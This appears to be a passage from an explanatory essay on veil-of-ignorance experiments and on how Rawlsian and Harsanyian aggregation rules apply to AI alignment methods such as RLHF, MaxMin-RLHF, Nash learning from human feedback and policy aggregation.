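The last version measures only caution. It has the same odds and payments as the version with a veil, so any difference in choices between the two versions should come from concern about the other person. The table gives the average number of units students gave to the receiver's role.

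| Version | All | Men | Women | Chose equal payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known dictator | 1.6 | 0.8 | 2.4 | – |
| Uncertain role, nobody else affected | 3.1 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4% |
| Uncertain role, another person affected | 3.5 | 2.8 | 5.0 | 14% |

Students gave about twice as much behind the veil as when they knew they were the dictator, and caution explains most of this increase. Men gave almost the same amount on average whether or not their choice affected someone else. Women gave 1.3 units more when it did, which suggests that they also cared about equality. Only 40 women took part in the version with the veil, so their average is less precise than the men's.

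Behind the veil, 25% of women and 9% of men chose equal payments, which is what maximin requires here. Hörisch points out that this choice doesn't have to come from extreme caution, since someone who doesn't mind risk could choose 4 and 4 because she thinks equal payments are fair. Harsanyi excludes this possibility by having the observer choose as if facing a gamble. But if a deliberator already cares about equality, her choice is partly a moral judgement that can't have come from the veil.

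Like Bob when Harsanyi's observer divided wealth between him and Andrea, the receiver benefits half as much from each unit. By the formula used for Bob and Andrea, someone with a ρ of about 0.4 would choose 3.1 units, the average in the version without another person.

Even when the choice affected another person, the average student gave the receiver 29% of the units, and the average woman gave 42%. Both are less than half, so they fail Moreno-Ternero and Roemer's test of priority for the less able. This only weakly supports their doubt that ordinary caution would protect Bob, because the students were dividing a few euros and nobody had described the receiver as ill or disabled.

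Another way to measure concern for others is to remove the person's own stake. Aguiar and colleagues found that ideal observers, who had no stake and no information about their position in society, proposed much more equal distributions than people behind a veil who would receive one of the shares. Durante and colleagues found a small difference in the other direction. When a random draw decided earnings, students chose an average tax of 49% for other people and about 54% when they would also be taxed. A personal stake behind a veil can therefore lead people to choose more or less equality, depending on whether they are more worried about ending up poor or more attracted by the chance of being rich.

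### Do people change their rule or follow their interests?

Most of these experiments record a tax rate or a division of money. If someone votes for a high tax before learning that she is rich and a low one afterwards, she may have changed her mind about what is fair, or she may simply want to keep the money.

Durante and colleagues' results mostly support the second explanation. With no stake, students chose taxes of about 49% when earnings were random and 37% when they came from the quiz. After learning their ranks, the top ten chose an average tax of 21% and everyone else chose 83%. The source of the earnings no longer made a systematic difference. Cetre and colleagues saw the same change. Before people knew their ranks, 71% of choices favoured the more equal payments when luck decided the ranks, compared with 57% when performance did. The gap disappeared when people learned their ranks.

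It is unlikely that so many people stopped believing in merit when they learned their rank. Their earlier views still had some influence. Among students whose own earnings would be highest with no tax, about a third chose a positive tax anyway. At similar ranks, students who had chosen higher taxes for other people also chose higher taxes for themselves, but this effect was small compared with the effect of rank. Durante and colleagues also warn that everyone chose for others first, so some students may have wanted to look consistent, while others may have felt free to be selfish after being generous.

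The ventilator studies are different because they asked for a moral judgement about what a doctor may do, and nobody stood to gain from their answer. In the control group, most older people rejected a policy that most young people accepted. The veil-of-ignorance exercise removed this difference, so the difference probably didn't come from a settled disagreement between generations. Knowing their own age seems to have affected which principle people found more convincing, saving more years of life or serving whoever came first.

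Self-interest can also affect how far people take a shared principle. Huang and colleagues cite a study in which American and Chinese participants divided the cost of reducing climate change between their countries. Both groups thought the United States should pay more than half, but the Chinese participants thought it should pay much more and the Americans only somewhat more.

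## What has the procedure chosen for AI systems?

When people behind a veil of ignorance chose a principle for an AI assistant, most chose to have it help whoever was worst off. Developers who train language models also have to weigh some people's preferences against others', but a common method follows neither Rawls's rule nor Harsanyi's.

### Fair principles instead of true ones

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, starts from Rawls's observation that reasonable people will continue to disagree about morality. Even if a developer had found the true moral theory, she couldn't prove it to everyone, and building it into a powerful AI system would impose her values on people who reject them. Gabriel therefore looks for a fair way to choose principles. One option is to use principles that people with different beliefs already share, such as human rights. Another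 is to combine everyone's views by voting or adding them up. The third is to ask which principles people would choose behind a veil of ignorance.

Gabriel's deliberators know neither their place in society nor their own moral beliefs. They need to know what kind of AI they are choosing for, because they might want different principles for a personal assistant and a system that helps run hospitals. In most cases, he expects them to agree that AI should be safe and should not do things that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he thinks they would want people to keep some control over AI, since they know they will have their own lives to lead.

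He also suggests, tentatively, that deliberators who don't know how rich they are might oppose large gaps between the people who gain from AI and those who lose out. The strongest version of this principle would require AI to bring the greatest benefit to the least well off. If this version were applied globally, a system would not count as aligned until it benefited the world's poorest people.

We can derive the safety principle from almost any rule, because everyone gains from a system that causes fewer accidents and is otherwise just as good. The distributive principle is harder to derive because Harsanyi's observer would accept a large gap between winners and losers if the winners gained enough. Gabriel's prediction therefore depends on how cautious the deliberators are and whether they know their odds.

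Gabriel points out that engineering can favour one answer too. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. This resembles utilitarianism, in which the right action is also the one that maximises a quantity. It is less obvious how to train such a system to respect rights or ensure that everyone has enough. Developers could therefore end up with a utilitarian system because it was easier to build.

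### Harsanyi's theorem as a design for AI

Some researchers have a more principled reason for adding up utilities. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain how they use the theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955, which does not itself need a veil. Suppose that every person's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, that the AI system's preferences do too, and that everyone agrees on how likely each result is. Suppose also that whenever everyone prefers one prospect to another, the system does as well. Its utility for an outcome *x* must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

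*U*(*x*) = *w*₁*U*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*U*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ(*x*)

Harsanyi used the veil of ignorance to argue for giving each person's utility equal weight. As Andrea and Bob's case showed, equal weights still leave us without a common scale for their utilities. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) nevertheless cites Harsanyi's theorem as a reason to train language models on the average of their users' utilities.

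Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that developers rarely collect the kind of preferences the theorem is about. Suppose most users tell a developer they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories. Their answers may be a good guide to what users would enjoy, but they leave out the copyright owners. Adding up people's judgements about what is harmful can also go wrong. If most of them don't notice an antisemitic trope, a model trained on their answers will probably repeat it.

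In the first case, we could give copyright holders a veto. In the second, we could ask the people most likely to be harmed, or even defer to whoever objects most strongly. These procedures look like contractualism and maximin, but a utilitarian could support them too. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues stress, the procedure that best serves a moral standard need not resemble it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have deeper objections to making humanity's total preferences the goal of AI. People may have no common scale for comparing their gains and losses, and no system could work out the best plan for everyone. Developers also have to answer to investors and governments, so they are unlikely to build an impartial planner. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather have the people affected negotiate separate standards for each kind of system. If people can't agree, developers could use the standards that people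 would accept under suitable conditions. Someone then has to specify those conditions, and a veil of ignorance is one way to do so. The criticism therefore counts more against summing preferences than against choosing principles behind a veil.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which Gabriel co-wrote, adds that a ranking of preferences leaves out people's reasons. If someone scrolls through social media for hours, the record of their choices looks the same whether they value it or can't stop. Harsanyi's observer similarly couldn't tell Bob's illness from a cultivated love of champagne.

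### Four fields and an AI assistant

Weidinger, McKee, Gabriel and colleagues (2023) tested Gabriel's proposal in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*. They recruited 2,508 people in the United Kingdom for five online studies and analysed data from the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test.

Each participant joined a group of four who harvested trees in separate fields. Some fields had many more trees than others, and participants expected a bonus for each tree they harvested. The other three members were really bots, although in most of the studies the researchers said they were people. An AI assistant would add to some of the harvests, and the participant chose one of two principles for it:

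- "Collect as many trees as possible."
- Collect trees for the players who start the round at the greatest disadvantage.

The assistant could collect more in a dense field, so maximising the harvest meant helping players who were already ahead. The control group knew which field was theirs when they chose, while the veil group found out afterwards.

| Study | What was different | People analysed | Odds ratio for helping the worst off (95% interval) |
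|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic version | 209 | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | Larger repeat | 776 | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | Participants played a live game | 707 | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | Participants knew the others were bots | 213 | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | Principles had only the labels "A" and "B" | 196 | No significant effect |

An odds ratio of 2.6 means that if half the people in a comparison group chose to help the worst off, about 72% would do so behind the veil. A ratio of 9.3 would raise the figure to 90%, but that estimate comes from a small study and has a very wide interval, so the two large studies are a better guide.

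After the harvest, the researchers gave each participant a new field at random and asked which principle they would choose for another, hypothetical round. Some people who had chosen to help the worst off, and had received that help, now had a dense field and would benefit from switching. In study 2, 66% of these people in the veil group kept their principle, compared with 30% in the control group. Among people who had chosen to maximise the harvest and then moved from a dense field to a sparse one, 29% of the veil group and 33% of the control group kept their principle.

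Weidinger and colleagues compare this with Rawls's idea that people should still endorse their principles once the veil has lifted. The veil may have made people more committed, but it also changed who chose each principle. Suppose 30 of every 100 people always want to help the worst off, and the other 70 follow their own interests. In the control group, all 100 would choose that principle if they had a sparse field, but only 30 would keep it after moving to a dense one. Behind the veil, the 70 don't know which principle suits them. If half of them choose to help the worst off, 65 people choose that principle and 30 of them, or 46%, keep it. The share who keep it would rise from 30% to 46% without anyone becoming more committed. In this example, the change in who chose the principle explains some of the gap but not all of it.

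The loyalty effect also appeared in studies 1 and 3, but not when participants knew the others were bots or when the principles had no descriptions. The study 3 result should be read with some caution, because the researchers excluded from this part of the analysis 421 people who had harvested so much or so little in the live game that their position no longer matched their field.

### Did people choose maximin?

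Weidinger and colleagues call the principle of helping the worst off prioritarian, but they define it as maximising the minimum harvest, which is a form of maximin. People's preference for this principle doesn't show that they accept maximin, because they had only one alternative.

To see why, suppose the assistant can visit two fields, and each visit adds two trees in a sparse field or four in a dense one. These numbers are invented.

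| What the assistant does | Field 1 | Field 2 | Field 3 | Field 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Helps the worst off | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 7 |
| Maximises the harvest | 2 | 4 | 12 | 14 | 8 |
| Guarantees everyone 4, then maximises | 4 | 4 | 8 | 14 | 7.5 |

Someone who wants a floor of four trees likes the last option best. If she can choose only between helping the worst off and maximising the harvest, she will help the worst off, because maximising leaves someone with two trees. A follower of Harsanyi could make the same choices, since with an equal chance of getting each field and a risk aversion ρ of 0.75, she ranks the last option first, helping the worst off second and maximising last. Most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups chose a floor when they could. Weidinger and colleagues suggest offering mixed principles like this one in future studies.

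The conflict between the two principles also depends on where the assistant is most productive. It did more good in dense fields, just as a dollar did more for Andrea than for Bob. If it were better at helping people in sparse fields, helping them could raise both the lowest harvest and the total. An AI tutor might work like this if it helped most where there were no teachers. Deliberators who favored different rules could then still agree on what the tutor should do.

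### Fairness or caution?

Weidinger and colleagues conclude that the veil made people think about fairness and didn't just measure their caution. They asked participants to explain their choice, and raters who didn't know each person's group marked the answers that mentioned fairness or equality. In study 1, these mentions accounted for 51.2% of the variation (*R*²) in choices behind the veil. Attitude to risk accounted for 6.5%, and neither measure of political views accounted for more than 2.5%.

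This comparison favours the stated reasons over the risk figure, because we would expect an explanation of a choice to match the choice better than a separate questionnaire does. The researchers asked for reasons after people had chosen and seen the result, and someone who has just helped the worst off is likely to call that fair, whatever her motive. The risk figure comes from a questionnaire about people's attitudes, which may be a poor guide to how they feel about a bonus of up to £1.50.

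The use of bots also makes it less clear that participants chose out of fairness. In study 4, they knew that nobody else would benefit, but the veil still made them more likely to help the worst off. They may have treated the bots fairly out of habit, and mentions of fairness predicted choices better than risk attitudes did (29.8% against 8.9%). But caution is a simpler explanation, since each participant could have ended up with the worst field. Caution also explained most of what people gave up in Hörisch's experiment.

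Study 5 shows how much the wording may matter. The options were labelled only "A" and "B", though bar charts still showed who would get what. People in the veil group mentioned fairness more often than the control group, but they weren't significantly more likely to help the worst off. Weidinger and colleagues think people need a verbal description to reason about a principle. The word "disadvantaged" might also have helped persuade people in the other studies. A description such as "collect trees in the fields that have the fewest" would help separate these explanations. Study 5 was also the smallest study, so it could have missed a modest effect.

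Even so, the results support Gabriel's tentative prediction. When the researchers described the two options in words, as helping the worst off or maximising the total, people who didn't know their own position were more likely to choose helping the worst off. We can't tell whether it mattered that the helper was an AI, because no group chose a principle for a human helper.

### The average and maximin in training

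Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a common way to train language models. People compare pairs of responses, and a "reward model" learns to predict which ones they prefer. The language model then learns to give responses that the reward model scores highly. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) writes the goal of this last step as:

maximise E[*R*(*x*, *y*)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here *x* is the user's prompt, *y* is the response and *R* is its predicted reward. E is the average over the responses the model might give, and π is the probability of each one. KL measures how far these probabilities have moved from π_ref, their values before this stage of training, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized.

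The three outcomes from the first section can illustrate this if we treat them as possible responses and Bob's and Andrea's welfare as the rewards. A gives Bob 1 and Andrea 9, B gives them 4 each, and C gives them 3 and 6. If the model starts out equally likely to give each response and β is 1, the best probabilities are proportional to *e* raised to the power of each reward. Rewarding the model with the average of the two people's welfare then makes it give A about 51% of the time, C 31% and B 19%. Cutting β to 0.1 raises A's share to more than 99%.

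*MPO* (2025) describes MaxMin-RLHF, a method by Chakraborty and colleagues that uses a separate reward for each group of people and maximises the lowest one. In our example with β at 1, this method makes the model give B about 71% of the time, C 26% and A 4%, the same as training on Bob's rewards alone. *MPO* explains that the maximin goal is equivalent to maximising a weighted average of the groups' rewards, using whichever weights make that average lowest. Here those weights are one for Bob and zero for Andrea.

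As early as 2014, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* considered an AI that would maximise the lowest utility any human assigned to an outcome, as a Rawlsian alternative to maximising the average. It warned that such a system would help only the least contented people, which might not be politically realistic. The rule also has a moral problem, because the least contented person may be rich and hard to please. Rawls avoided this by measuring primary goods rather than utility.

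*Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (2024) gives simulated agents a module that uses maximin to judge how their behaviour affects others while they learn shared norms. As in MaxMin-RLHF, the researchers chose maximin themselves and cited its standing as a principle of fairness, so the veil of ignorance was at most a famous precedent for their choice.

### What pooled feedback does

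Developers often train a single reward model on everyone's pooled comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says a model trained this way optimises "an implicit aggregation rule". We can work out which rule by supposing 100 people compare two responses, X and Y.

| Group | Welfare from X | Welfare from Y |
|---|---|---|
| 60 people | 6 | 4 |
| 40 people | 0 | 10 |
| Average | 3.6 | 6.4 |
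| Lowest | 0 | 4 |

Harsanyi's rule and maximin both select Y. But if everyone picks the response they prefer, X wins 60% of the comparisons, and the reward model learns to score X higher. On the usual assumption that people make more mistakes when two responses are close, X still wins about 53% of the comparisons.

This happens because a comparison records which response someone prefers but gives little information about how strongly they prefer it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report a proof that pooled RLHF is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points for its place in each person's ranking. So even if Harsanyi's theorem is a good reason to add up utilities, it doesn't justify this method. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by examining what would happen if some people's feedback counted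 slightly more. If the weights were already best for total welfare, no such change would increase it. Pooled RLHF guarantees only that the good and bad effects cancel out on average, so giving more weight to particular people could still raise the total.

Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, does without reward scores. A preference model estimates *P*(π ≻ π′), the chance that people will prefer a response from model π to one from a rival π′. Leaving out a term like the KL penalty, the goal is:

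maximise over π the minimum over π′ of *P*(π ≻ π′)

The method therefore trains a model to do as well as possible against its toughest rival. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) describes the solution as the equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a model trained this way on a text summarisation task had a win rate of 0.598 against the same model trained with RLHF. The equilibrium is harder to compute, however, because training has to find the best model and its toughest rival together.

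The formula's maximum and minimum have little to do with Rawls, because the minimum is taken over rival models rather than over people. In the example, 60% of people prefer X, so no rival can beat a model that always answers X, even though the other 40% get nothing from it. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) connects Nash learning to a voting system and counts support for the majority's preferences as an advantage. The win rate of 0.598 likewise measures how often people prefer the responses, not how the people who dislike them fare.

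### Rules that need no common scale

Adding up rewards also requires a common scale, which people's choices don't reveal. To avoid needing one, *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) replaces rewards with ranks. For each person, it scores a policy (a complete plan for how a system will act) by the share of all possible policies that she likes less.

Suppose an AI assistant has one hour to divide between Andrea and Bob. Each wants as much of its time as possible, but a minute does Bob half as much good as it does Andrea. If we maximise total welfare, Andrea gets the whole hour. We could instead rank each division for each person by the percentage of possible divisions that are worse for them. Giving Andrea 45 minutes and Bob 15 then ranks at 75% for her and 25% for him. The lower of the two ranks is highest when each gets 30 minutes.

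This is a simple case of quantile fairness, which Alamdari and colleagues found especially appealing when they compared several rules in experiments. Another of their rules lets any share of the people veto the same share of the policies. Andrea and Bob can then each veto every division that gives them less than 30 minutes, so they again get 30 minutes each. The Borda count is less helpful, because the two ranks add up to 100% however we divide the hour.

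Using ranks prevents Bob from losing all of the assistant's time just because he benefits less from it. This passes Moreno-Ternero and Roemer's test of priority for the less able, with time in place of wealth. But Bob would still get only 30 minutes if he needed 99 times as much help as Andrea, because ranks don't reflect the size of people's needs or the scale of their rewards.

*Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism* (Garrabrant, 2022) recommends the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of people's gains. Garrabrant describes this rule as a choice behind a veil of ignorance, in which the deliberator maximises the average of the logarithms of people's expected utilities. If she has an equal chance of being each person, this gives the same result as maximising the product. Doubling one person's utilities adds the same constant to every option's score, so it can't change which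 option wins.

When Andrea and Bob both start from zero, option C has the highest product of utilities. Garrabrant shows that we can then rescale people's utilities so that the utilitarian and maximin rules support the same choice. In our example, dividing Bob's utilities by 3 and Andrea's by 6 gives each of them a utility of 1 in C.

| Outcome | Bob, rescaled | Andrea, rescaled | Sum | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
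| A | 0.33 | 1.50 | 1.83 | 0.33 |
| B | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| C | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

C has the highest minimum and ties with B for the highest sum. We chose the scale after finding the answer, so this doesn't prove that Harsanyi and Rawls agreed. Anyone who thinks we can compare Bob's welfare with Andrea's will want to use the true scale, even if the two rules then give different answers.

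The product also depends on a starting point. If Bob would have 2 without an agreement, A would leave him worse off, so it is ruled out. The product of the gains is then 8 in B and 6 in C, so B is now chosen. For an AI system, the starting point could be a world without the system, or one in which each company or country builds its own. The second starting point would favour whoever could build the best system alone, much as Braithwaite's solution favoured the trumpeter.

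The product can also miss an improvement if we leave some options out. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* gives an example in which Alice and Bob split some tokens equally, although both would be better off if Bob took all the tokens and paid Alice. People who share a language model usually can't pay each other for better answers, but companies and governments that negotiate over a shared system could.

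Alamdari and colleagues mention research by Zhong and others that applies the Nash product and egalitarian rules to human feedback. Despite its name, Nash learning from human feedback doesn't use the Nash product.

### Language models as deliberators

A language model has no class, sex or nationality to forget, so it might seem a good candidate to choose behind the veil. *Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) contrasts Rawls's method, which takes away people's identities, with a model trained on the writing of people in many positions. Neuman calls the model's standpoint a "view from everywhere" but doesn't assume it is neutral. Rich and educated people produce more of the text that models learn from, and developers then train models to sound fair and inclusive.

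If a model recommends helping the poor, it could be reasoning as Rawls did, averaging the opinions in its training data, repeating the views of influential institutions, or using language that its developers rewarded. To tell these apart, Neuman proposes asking the model the same question with no assigned identity, with a particular one such as employer or worker, and with an unknown position behind a veil. The researcher could also tell it the odds of each position. He suggests using made-up groups such as Orins, Belans and Taves, so that the model can't fall back on what people usually say about real ones.

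Suppose there are 60 Orins, 30 Belans and 10 Taves, and the model has to choose one of three policies. The welfare figures are ours, not Neuman's.

| Policy | Orins | Belans | Taves | Average per person | Average per group | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 8.0 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 5.4 | 7 | 3 |

A model that maximises expected welfare should choose policy 1 if it has an equal chance of being each person, and policy 3 if it has an equal chance of being in each group. If it chooses policy 2 whatever odds it is given, it is behaving as if it follows maximin. If its choice changes when we only replace the Taves with a familiar minority, it is responding to the name.

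Neuman would also compare models before and after developers train them to be good assistants. If the concern for the worst off appears only after this training, it probably came from the developers or from the people whose feedback they used.

In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) had two models negotiate the allocation of hospital care over three rounds of debate, without a veil of ignorance. Neither model's own allocation was ethically adequate, but the one they agreed on could meet standards of fairness that neither would have met alone. Models that the researchers had explicitly aligned still leaned towards particular ethical frameworks.

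That tendency would matter behind a veil too. Participants in Weidinger and colleagues' experiment expected to get fewer trees if they chose badly, whereas a language model can describe an attitude to risk without having anything to lose. Its choice also depends on the feedback used to train it. If developers had pooled that feedback in a way that favoured the majority, and then asked the model which aggregation rule to use, its answer might only reflect the rule they had already applied.
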